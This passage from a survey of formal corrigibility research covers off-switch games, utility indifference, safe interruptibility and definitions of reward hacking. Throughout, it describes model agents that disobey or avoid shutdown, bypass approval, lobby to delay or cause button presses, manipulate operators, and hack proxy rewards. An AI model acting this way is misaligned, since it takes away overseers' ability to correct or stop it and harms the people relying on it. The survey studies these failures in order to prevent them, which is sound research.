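If the robot decides for itself after hearing the answer, the result also assumes that the robot maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth notes that a robot that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because it could be misled. A robot that isn't sure it will update correctly may also refuse. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real systems will at best approximate it.

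### Costly questions and repeated decisions

The original game also assumes that asking has no downside, but a person needs time to consider each question, and the robot has to wait for the answer. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) drops this assumption and two others. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework in which a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to learn.) In the example with a 20% chance of harm, asking a person who always answers correctly is worthwhile only if the time it takes reduces the payoff by less than 1.2. With a 1% chance of harm, the limit is 0.06.

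This is the easiest change to accept, because few people would want a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug. Freedman and Gleave aren't sure whether to call a robot corrigible if it acts without asking when it is reasonably confident, but still shuts down when told to.

A second change lets the game last for many rounds. Suppose the robot can take an action worth −1 or one worth +1 in each of 100 rounds. It proposes the −1 action, and the person tells it to shut off. The robot correctly concludes that the action is bad, but it has 99 rounds left in which to find a better one, so it skips a turn and stays on. Freedman and Gleave restore deference by letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut off". A person who wanted another proposal would say "wait", so the robot can infer from "shut off" that none of its actions is worth taking.

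Their third change lets the person make mistakes, which become more likely when the robot proposes a long, complicated plan. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but this would multiply the number of questions and the burden of asking them. Freedman and Gleave note that when their robots fail to defer, the robots still usually pause or look for more information, and are unlikely to do what the person has just rejected.

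### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files, and an AI assistant has code to do it. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

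| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person should approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern, the person still approves only on version 2.0, but the average payoff rises to 7/4. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time, even though both want the same thing.

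If the person could also see the type of code, always waiting would be worth 2, the best possible result. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that the assistant can always defer if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can reduce deference. They show this with a third version of the operating system and two new types of code:

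| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the best plan is for the assistant always to wait and for the person to approve only on 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the person sees the whole number, the best plan is for the assistant to run code A without asking and wait for approval only when it has code B. The person then knows that any request concerns code B and can safely approve it on version 1.1. This raises the average payoff to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant always waited.

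Giving the assistant *less* information can also make it defer less, and so can letting it send more messages to the person. In one construction, a single extra message changes an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. If both sides play as well as possible, more information or communication never lowers the average payoff, even when it reduces deference. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice, but it is realistic to assume that the assistant and the person have different information. A coding assistant, for instance, may have read thousands of lines of code that its user has never seen.

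An assistant may also fail to ask because it expects the person to ignore the warning. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot whose sensors show that a shelf is about to collapse. Taking an item from it would be worth −840 to the operator, while taking one from a sound shelf would be worth +430. The operator can't see the damage and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%, so taking the item looks worth +49 on average. The robot goes ahead without asking, because the operator would approve anyway and asking would lower the payoff by 100, and the shelf collapses.

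Deference returns if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. The operator then learns of the danger from the request and stops the robot. Tong calculates that this arrangement is worth 96 more on average than never asking. The failure also depends on the robot being able only to go ahead or ask. In the original game, it could also switch itself off.

### A robot with the wrong model

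The robots discussed so far have sound beliefs about what people might want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers one that may have a programming error. The robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person knows which value is correct and tells the robot what to do, but the robot decides whether to comply. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot calculate the risky action's value as 2 or 54.

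The faulty system is still uncertain about what the person wants, but it rates the risky action above the safe one in either case, so it ignores every order, including an order to shut down. In 5% of all cases the person loses 50 as a result, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Nothing else in the game is worth more than 2, so the person expects to lose overall whatever orders they give.

Carey argues that such errors are realistic and that an off switch exists for cases in which other safeguards have failed. To rely on the 2016 theorem, designers would need a correct reward function and correct starting beliefs, both implemented without serious bugs. Gleave replies in a comment that any method can fail if people implement it badly, though some are more fragile than others. Gleave adds that the researchers who developed CIRL never believed it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions.

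Even a small mistake in the robot's beliefs can matter when the person also makes mistakes. With correct beliefs, our robot defers to a person who errs up to 27% of the time. Suppose instead that it wrongly rules out the harmful case and is certain that its action is worth +4. Waiting still ties with acting if the person never errs, but if the person makes any mistakes, the robot acts without asking.

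The Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised a related objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. Once a robot has learned all it can about people's preferences, it has no further reason to consult them. This may be harmless if it has learned the right preferences, but not if its model could never represent them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color and is unsure only what that color is.

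Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. In their game, the robot can learn about *U* only from the person's decision. If it could learn *U* another way, it might disable the switch, find out, and then decide. In our example, free and reliable information from elsewhere would give the robot the full 3.2 without asking, so it would bypass anyone who ever made mistakes.

Observing people doesn't always reveal what they want. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if the same action is best under two different goals, seeing a person take it can't make the robot certain which goal the person has, however rational the person is.

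### Whether a better-informed robot should defer

Some defenders of this approach reply that a robot shouldn't always defer. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, point out that a self-driving car should hand over control to an owner who thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches it to manual by accident. They model a robot that receives a series of orders and uses them to infer what the person wants. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model is correct, the best robot sometimes disobeys, and it does better than one that obeys every order.

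Neth grants that refusing to defer can be rational from the robot's point of view. If its starting beliefs are reasonable, we may agree with its refusal. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly. If deference depends on the robot's starting beliefs about those preferences, designers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

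A robot with bad beliefs can reason in exactly the same way as one with good beliefs, and be just as sure that the person is mistaken. The incentive to defer is therefore weakest when the robot is confidently wrong, which is when people most need to be able to stop it. This is a strong argument against treating that incentive as a guarantee that the robot will defer.

Milli and colleagues accept much of this. In their simulations, a robot whose model left out something the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant features was more obedient than it needed to be but still did better than a blindly obedient one. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

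"Should Robots Be Obedient?" proposes a way to detect when a robot's model of a person is wrong. The robot obeys every order for a trial period, and if its model can't explain those orders, it keeps obeying permanently. This helped in the paper's simulations, but Carey describes a robot that would pass the test despite having a bad model. The robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, so its predictions of the person's orders look perfect, but after the trial it always performs the bad one. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown orders permanently.

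Gleave defends a compromise in which the robot asks only when it is uncertain, provided its confidence matches how often it is right. That may be what people want from a household assistant, but a rare failure matters more when the action is irreversible. Neth uses the AI researcher Stuart Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange.

Carey proposes making shutdown depend on as little of the system as possible. If the designers hard-code the system in the game with the sign error to obey shutdown orders, the person can order the safe action first and shut the system down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But if a faulty system can reach its goal by a route on which the switch doesn't work, it takes that route, and the person expects to lose again. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately,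 in a system that has no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it.

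## Utility indifference and what it leaves out

Utility indifference is an attempt to remove an agent's incentive to avoid shutdown by changing its utility function, even if nobody fully understands that function. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines an AI wired to explosives and a person holding the detonator. A capable AI that planned to turn against people would first take control of the detonator. But if it valued being blown up exactly as much as succeeding, it would probably skip this step, because a plan without it is simpler and less likely to fail.

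### A correction that cancels the incentive

Soares and colleagues apply this idea to their shutdown button. Let U_N be the utility of the agent's normal task and U_S the utility it gets from shutting down properly. After an action *a*, the agent's utility is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(*a*) if somebody does

where f(*a*) = E[U_N | no press, *a*] − E[U_S | press, *a*]

The first part of the correction f(*a*) pays the agent what it would expect from its task without a press. The second part takes away what it expects from shutting down. The incentive to influence the button then cancels:

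1. If nobody presses the button, the agent expects E[U_N | no press, *a*].
2. If somebody does, it expects E[U_S | press, *a*] + f(*a*), which comes to the same amount.
3. The chance of a press therefore makes no difference to the agent's expected utility.

The agent still shuts down after a button press, because by then f(*a*) is a fixed number and only U_S depends on what the agent does next.

In the earlier example, where the task was worth 10 and tampering cost 1, the agent left the button alone only if the value of shutting down fell within a certain range. With the correction, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and tampering in either direction is worth 9, whatever the value of shutting down.

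But the agent now plans badly. Suppose plan A yields 10 if nobody presses the button and 0 if somebody does, plan B yields 9 either way, and the chance of a press is 0.9. Without the correction, A is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 and B is worth 9. The corrected agent gets an extra 10 if somebody presses the button during plan A, so it values A at 10 and picks it. Soares and colleagues prove that until somebody presses the button, the agent always acts as if it were certain that nobody will.

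### Neglected machines and bad news

An agent that plans this way has no reason to prepare for shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine one that writes the software for heavy construction machines. Suppose the task is worth 10 if the machines ignore the shutdown button and 9.9 if they stop safely, because the safe software takes longer to write. After a press, the shutdown utility is −1,000 if the machines keep running and 0 if they stop. The correction for the unsafe software is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, which raises the agent's utility after a press from −1,000 to 10. The agent chooses the unsafe software because it yields 10 whether or not the button is pressed, while the safe software yields 9.9.

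For the same reason, it won't give up anything to keep the button working or to make its successors obedient. This violates the fourth of the 2015 requirements, which Soares and colleagues see as in tension with the fifth. An agent that cared only about its task would also keep the 0.1.

The correction can give the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] rises to 10 and the agent builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach the button might commit to doing something destructive whenever things went badly, so that people would press it.

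This failure depends on how the designers calculate the correction. Armstrong calculates a separate correction for each history leading up to the press. After tails, the agent would get only the value of tails without a press, which is 0, so it gains nothing from the arm. But if the arm guarantees a press after tails, the formula divides zero by zero. Armstrong therefore prefers to tie the outcome to something with a fixed probability, such as a quantum measurement. Soares and colleagues say that a later version, in Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), avoids the problem with the machines but still makes agents take bad gambles.

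The timing of the calculation matters too. Carey considers a version that gives the agent the utility it expects once it has reached a state where people can press the button. If it expects 8 from that state and 9 from a route that avoids it, it takes the other route. Carey suggests instead giving the agent the utility it would expect if it avoided shutdown.

### Making a reward depend on an event

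*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) separates three goals that people had pursued under the name of indifference. The first is to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence that event. The second is to make the agent behave as if an event will never happen. The third is to have the agent switch from one reward function to another without preparing for or resisting the switch. The shutdown correction is a way of switching reward functions, but it also makes the agent ignore the chance that someone will press the shutdown button.

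The first goal doesn't always require that kind of blindness. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a robot hands out "18 and over" wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It loses a point each time it checks someone's ID and each time a human inspector, who checks 1% of customers, finds a mistake. It gains a point for serving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. Half of the customers are adults, and the robot can judge this correctly by their looks two-thirds of the time. The robot gives everyone a wristband, because that earns it 0.99 points per customer, while going by looks would earn about 0.5.

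One solution makes the reward for drinks depend on whether the customer *would* have a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot can't change that answer, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to customers it believes are adults. But the reward no longer depends on the wristbands people actually wear, so nobody can use a wristband to direct the robot. Another solution rewards drinks only for customers the inspector has checked. This leaves people with real control, but it requires a check that the robot can neither influence nor rule out.

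Armstrong and O'Rourke also find a weakness in the correction for switching goals. An agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction, so it would have no reason to remove or protect it.

### Holtman's added terms

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) traces part of the 2015 failure to a modeling choice. Soares and colleagues' agent has a utility function outside the world, where nothing can alter it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman puts the reward function inside the world, where the agent or someone else could rewrite it.

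The corrections also differ in what they subtract. Armstrong and O'Rourke's subtracts what the agent itself will earn after the switch, while Holtman's subtracts what a properly obedient agent would earn from the same position. Suppose an obedient agent would earn 5 after a press, and one that had rewritten its shutdown goals would earn only 2 by the original standard. Under Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction, rewriting those goals lowers the subtraction from 5 to 2, so the agent loses nothing. Under Holtman's, the subtraction stays at 5, so the agent loses 3. Holtman proves that an agent with this correction has an incentive to preserve its shutdown goals, as long as there is some chance of a press.

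In Holtman's simulations, an agent runs a car factory. A new petrol car earns the agent 2 points and an electric car 1 until people press a button, after which each new petrol car loses it 2 points. The agent can build nine cars in a step instead of ten and use the remaining resources to lobby for a later press. It lobbies whenever it has any power to delay the press, unless the correction is applied, in which case it doesn't lobby.

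The problem with the machines remains, because an obedient agent would also do badly if it inherited machines it couldn't stop. Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 whenever an obedient agent would earn too little after a button press. When the factory agent can build a second assembly line, it now chooses one it can stop. But the shutdown reward counts only finished cars, so the agent could still build an unstoppable line that makes engines. Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer machines they can redirect, which is plausible but isn't part of the proof.

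Holtman concludes that the agent meets all five of the 2015 requirements. The proofs cover the first, that the agent shut down after the button is pressed, and the fifth, that it otherwise pursue its task. They assume that the agent succeeds in preserving its reward function. The requirements that the agent neither prevent nor cause a press depend on designers making tampering take substantial resources. In the simulation, the agent presses or disables the button if doing so raises that step's production by even 1%.

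The assumption about preserving the reward function can also fail. An outsider can persuade the agent to delete its correction by offering it six petrol cars. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the outsider would have to offer about 5,000 cars. Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to guarding against unlikely hazards, such as giant meteorites, and give in to threats that aren't very credible.

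*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) extends the method from a single button press to repeated updates of the agent's goals. Holtman proves that the agent always takes the action that would be best if its current reward function never changed. It therefore ignores coming changes to its goals, as the corrected agent did when it chose plan A. In one simulation, the agent halts production to build petrol equipment just before people switch it to electric cars, so it never uses the equipment.

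Holtman compares this to a government office that keeps granting subsidies under an old policy until the new one takes effect, and argues that ignoring the coming change keeps the people at the top in control. This defense is reasonable if the result is some wasted equipment, but much weaker if the plan does serious damage when people interrupt it.

Lobbying can also return. In a second simulation, if people find that the agent has ignored an update, they disable its petrol equipment three steps later. The agent plans as if it will keep its current goal, so in its plan it ignores the update and loses the equipment. Delaying the update delays that loss. Holtman finds that the agent lobbies when each lobbying action delays the update by between 0.4 and 0.8 steps, but not when the delay is shorter or longer. The proofs still hold for this agent, so they don't rule out manipulation.

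### Setting the button instead of observing it

Soares and colleagues suggested that a different kind of reasoning might fix the problem with the coin. Carey and Everitt analyze a method of this kind called causal indifference, which Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

Here "do" means that we set the button's state from outside the model instead of observing it. If the agent has built the arm and observes that the button is up, it can infer that the coin landed heads. If we set the button to "up" ourselves, its position reveals nothing about the coin. The two methods give different answers in the examples above:

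| Choice | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A or plan B | A (10 against 9) | B (18 against 10) |
| Machines that ignore the button or machines that stop | Ignore it (10 against 9.9) | Stop (9.9 against −990) |
| Build the arm or just watch the coin | Build it (10 against 5) | Tie |

So these failures come from conditioning on the press, which indifference does not require. But causal indifference still doesn't use the true chance of a press. Even if that chance were only 1%, making plan A worth 9.9 and plan B 9, the agent would still choose B. Designers could weight the two cases differently, but the weights can't depend on what the agent does, or it would again have a reason to influence the button.

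An agent that doesn't try to influence the button may still leave people without control. Carey and Everitt give three conditions for keeping control, two of which, vigilance and caution, Nayebi borrowed. Vigilance means that the person requests shutdown whenever their evidence favors it. Caution means that shutting down does no harm on average, which prevents the agent from escaping shutdown by making itself indispensable. The third condition, obedience, means that the agent shuts down whenever the person requests it. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where H = 0 is a request to shut down and S = 0 means that the agent and any other agents it has built have done so.

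"Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms" calls an agent shutdown instructable if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. The paper proves that with such an agent, the person's utility is, on average, no lower than a neutral level.

Carey and Everitt distinguish this from shutting down at the right times for other reasons. Their example is a chatbot that manipulates its user, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the manipulated user asks. It shuts down when it should, but a user who wanted to be obeyed would be worse off than if the chatbot had shut down. Obedience and vigilance are necessary and sufficient for an agent to remain at least as good as shutdown when the user's values change, provided the change doesn't make a vigilant user careless.

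No earlier method that Carey and Everitt examine guarantees this without strong assumptions. For utility indifference, they have to assume that whatever is best for the task also keeps the person vigilant and leaves the system able to obey. For causal indifference, they can replace the second assumption with a weaker one, that some obedient policy exists, but they still have to assume that the best policy keeps the person vigilant. CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, produces an agent that shuts down when it should if, among other conditions, it learns the person's values exactly.

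The assumption about vigilance is the hardest to defend, and Carey and Everitt give a case in which it fails. An agent earns a small bonus for manipulating its operator, for a reason unrelated to shutdown. Both kinds of indifferent agent take the bonus, because indifference removes only one motive for misleading people and doesn't give the agent a motive to inform them. The operator then sometimes fails to request a shutdown that they need, and their expected utility is −1/4, compared with 0 if the agent had shut down.

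Carey and Everitt propose a fourth method, which maximizes the task reward among policies that meet all three conditions. It works whenever such a policy exists. But checking vigilance and caution directly requires the person's true utility function, and designers who had that could tell the agent to maximize it. Carey and Everitt acknowledge this and suggest looking for approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or favoring actions that people can reverse.

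### Agents that learn from interruptions

The agents discussed so far know how their world works and use that knowledge to plan. An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid shutdown simply because interruptions lower its rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them inside. When it rains, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, so it may learn to stay indoors.

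Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own behavior instead of compensating the agent for it. The forced action counts as if the agent had chosen it. An agent is safely interruptible if it still learns, in the long run, to behave as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether this works depends on the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate Q(s, a) of how valuable each action *a* is in each state *s*. After an action brings a reward *r* and leads to a new state s′, each method moves its estimate toward a target:

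Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

Q-learning updates its estimates using the best next action, even if a person forces the agent to take another. Sarsa uses the forced action, so interruptions can lower its estimates. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, with γ = 0.5, one course of action is worth 2 without interruptions, and a second, which is never interrupted, is worth 1.8. If people interrupt the first at least half the time, its value falls to 1.75 or less and Sarsa learns to avoid it, while Q-learning still learns to prefer it. A small change restores the guarantee for Sarsa. After an interruption, the agent updates its estimate using an action it would have chosen itself.

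The proofs for these two methods assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and tries every action in every state infinitely often. The first assumption rules out permanent damage, such as a button that nobody can repair. Interruptions must also sometimes fail, because otherwise the agent might never explore enough, though the chance of failure can shrink toward zero. The guarantee applies only in the long run, so an agent may avoid interruptions while it is still learning.

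Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result, which holds on average over time, for an idealized agent in any deterministic world that a computer could simulate. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust behavior directly, can easily be made safe in the same way. This gap matters because developers often train language models with such methods.

Even a safely interruptible agent has the same planning problem as the agent that chose plan A, because it learns to act as if it will never be interrupted again. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of an agent that people interrupt for an hour at 2 a.m. every night. The agent shouldn't resist, but it should plan its work so that the interruption does little harm. They think this may require a completely different solution.

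## Reward hacking as a property of all possible policies

An agent that never resists interruption can still pursue the wrong goal, because its designers rarely write down exactly the reward they want. The reward they train the agent on is the proxy reward, and the one they care about is the true reward. An agent hacks its reward when it raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. In a boat-racing game, for example, an agent spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course.

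Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two rewards are hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. More exactly, they are hackable relative to an environment and a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the values of a policy under the two rewards. Ties don't count. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Trivial and equivalent rewards can never produce a reversal, so the interesting question is whether any other pair is safe.

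The definition makes no assumption about how the agent learns. Skalse and colleagues chose it because designers can't reliably predict whether an agent will find the best policy or which policies it will learn along the way.

### A cleaning robot

In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and its total reward is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans.

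| True rewards (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes |

With proxy rewards of 1, 0 and 0, cleaning only the attic earns 1 and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, but under the true reward they earn 1 and 2. In the last row, cleaning the attic and bedroom earns more than cleaning only the kitchen under the proxy, but under the true reward the kitchen earns 3 and the other two rooms earn 2.5. Roughly, a designer can leave out details that together matter no more than any single detail the proxy includes.

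Both safe proxies become hackable if the robot can randomize. In the first row, suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and flips a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom. This policy earns 0.5 by the proxy and 1.5 by the true reward. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 by both, so switching to it raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

### Why randomizing makes almost every proxy hackable

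Suppose an agent has three options with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 and proxy rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0. Both rewards rank the options in the same order, so if the agent must pick a single option, any switch that raises the proxy reward also raises the true reward. Suppose instead that it picks the first option 60% of the time and the third 40%. Its expected reward is then 0.6 by either measure. Switching to the second option raises the proxy reward to 0.9 but lowers the true reward to 0.5.

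We can draw every mixture as a point in a triangle with one option at each corner. Both rewards are averages weighted by probabilities, so each rises steadily in one fixed direction across the triangle. If the two directions differ, some direction raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A short step that way from any point inside the triangle gives a reversal. The only exceptions are rewards that rise in the same direction, which are equivalent, and rewards that don't rise at all, which are trivial.

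The same picture applies to Markov decision processes if we replace probabilities with visit counts, the discounted totals used earlier to compare an agent's options. Policies that give every action some chance fill a solid region in the space of visit counts. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains a solid region, however small, every pair of rewards is hackable on that set unless the two are equivalent or one is trivial.

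Excluding bad policies doesn't prevent reward hacking. Suppose we consider only mixtures whose proxy value is within 0.1 of the best. A 90/10 mixture of the first and third options is worth 0.9 by either reward. A 50/50 mixture of the first and second is worth more by the proxy (0.95) but less by the true reward (0.75). Skalse and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for nearly optimal policies in general, and for nearly deterministic policies.

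The theorem doesn't measure how much true reward an agent could lose. If the second option had a proxy reward of 0.51, the pair would still be hackable, but any switch from a mixture of the first and third options to the second that raised the proxy reward would lower the true reward by less than 0.01. The theorem also doesn't imply that optimizing the proxy leads to a bad outcome. In the three-option example, an agent that optimizes the proxy completely picks the first option, which also has the highest true reward.

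### When the set of policies is finite

By contrast, Skalse and colleagues also prove that for a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward into its opposite and stopping the first time two policies tie. No preference has reversed by then, because two policies must tie before the preference between them can reverse. In the three-option example, proxy rewards of 1, 1 and 0 would work, because they make the first two options tie without reversing any preference.

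*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to the original statement the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy is equivalent to the true reward if it ranks them the same way, hackable if it reverses the ranking, and trivial if it makes them tie.

The choice of policy set is essential by the robot test, because the impossibility disappears when the set is finite. But solid regions are the more natural model of trained agents, since neural networks usually output a probability for each action. A computer can store only finitely many policies, so the finite result technically applies. However, that set is so dense that the first tie comes almost immediately, and the resulting proxy barely differs from the true reward. The finite result also gives designers no reason to think that the proxy they wrote is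 safe.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the impossibility result from wrong rewards to wrong beliefs about what actions do. It also relaxes the definition so that a reversal counts only if both values change by more than ε. If the relaxed definition is applied to rewards, the three-option proxy is acceptable whenever ε is at least 0.2, because the worst case, switching from a 70/30 mixture of the first and third options to the second, changes each reward by 0.2.

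The paper derives a safe planning horizon for an agent with wrong beliefs. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, ε is 1, and the agent's model misplaces at most 1% of the probability after any action. Then no reversal counts as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most 11 steps. Reducing the error to 0.01% raises this limit to 101 steps.

### Hacking relative to a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider the 2022 definition too restrictive and change it in two ways. First, they require the proxy to be reasonable. If designers rewarded the exact opposite of what they wanted, the true reward would fall, but Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't call that reward hacking. Second, they set a threshold below which performance counts as hacked.

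Both changes use a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. A reward counts as a proxy if its correlation *r* with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when people drive normally. Self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely while other cars waited indefinitely.

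The three-option proxy isn't hackable by this definition, whatever the base policy, because the option it scores highest is truly the best. But a search that started from the 60/40 mixture and stopped at the second option would still count as hacking.

Laidlaw and colleagues then prove that a policy can't do much harm if it stays close to the base policy:

true gain / σ_R ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain / σ_P − √((1 − *r*²) χ²)]

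The gains are measured from the base policy, and σ_R and σ_P are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under it. The term χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from those of the base policy. It is the average, over the new policy's visits, of

(new visit rate / base visit rate) − 1

The bound follows in three steps:

1. After rescaling, the proxy equals *r* times the true reward plus an error that is uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy.
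2. A policy can profit from the error only by visiting states and actions at different rates, and the square-root term limits how much.
3. Any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from the true reward.

Suppose the base policy picks each of the three options a third of the time. The correlation is then about 0.91. Always picking the first option gives χ² = 2 and a guaranteed true gain of 0.10, while the actual gain is 0.5. Always picking the second gives a guaranteed gain of 0, and the actual gain is also 0.

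The guarantee is weak for behavior that is rare under the base policy. If a policy always takes an action that the base policy takes one time in a thousand, χ² is 999. With a correlation of 0.9 between the proxy and the true reward, the proxy would have to rise by almost 14 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. If the base policy never takes the action, the theorem doesn't apply.

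Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five environments. In the language-model case, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
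| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin doses | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the base policy in every case, and adding the penalty produced one that was better. In the pandemic simulation, however, the improvement closed only about 11% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train the language model on its "true" reward because they found that this reward could be hacked too.

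The penalty for departing from the base policy has to cover the situations the agent reaches as well as its actions. Developers of language models usually penalize changes in the probabilities of responses, which is equivalent for single replies. But giving a patient slightly less insulin each time changes the actions only a little and can still push glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Penalizing only changes in actions produced insulin and pandemic policies that were slightly worse than the base policy.

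This variant gives a usable guarantee instead of an impossibility result, but designers have to supply a decent base policy and estimate *r*, which depends on the true reward they can't measure. The experiments also report the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that a policy optimal for its repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

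### What "inevitable" means

Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. This conclusion rests on two results that depend on *D*, the number of states in a task, and are narrower than the general lower bound described earlier. That bound, MN² log(1/ε) bits for *N* agents to agree within ε on *M* objectives, doesn't depend on *D*.

The first covers agents with unlimited computing power. They must exchange at least on the order of

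MN² × [Dν + log(1/ε)]

bits in the worst case, where ν measures how far apart their starting beliefs are. If 30 yes-or-no features describe a state, *D* is about a billion, and each further feature doubles it. The result assumes that no single bit shifts the odds by more than a constant factor, and that the agents first build shared starting beliefs by a particular method.

The second result covers agents with limited computing power that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. For every sampling-tree protocol, some task and some pair of agents require at least on the order of 1/ν samples before the agents send their first message. Nayebi constructs a case in which ν is about e^(−D), where D is the number of states, so a task with 20 states takes roughly 485 million samples.

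"Inevitable" therefore means that every protocol of a certain type requires a very large amount of resources on at least one task. As with the general bound, other tasks may be easier. The disagreement in the hardest case is also tiny. Objectives lie between 0 and 1, so beliefs that differ by e^(−20) change an objective's average value by about a billionth at most. Such a difference matters mainly if the rare state is a catastrophe that barely affects the average, so Nayebi recommends concentrating tests on the situations most important for safety. In *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi grants that enough resources to cover the whole state space would avoid the problem.

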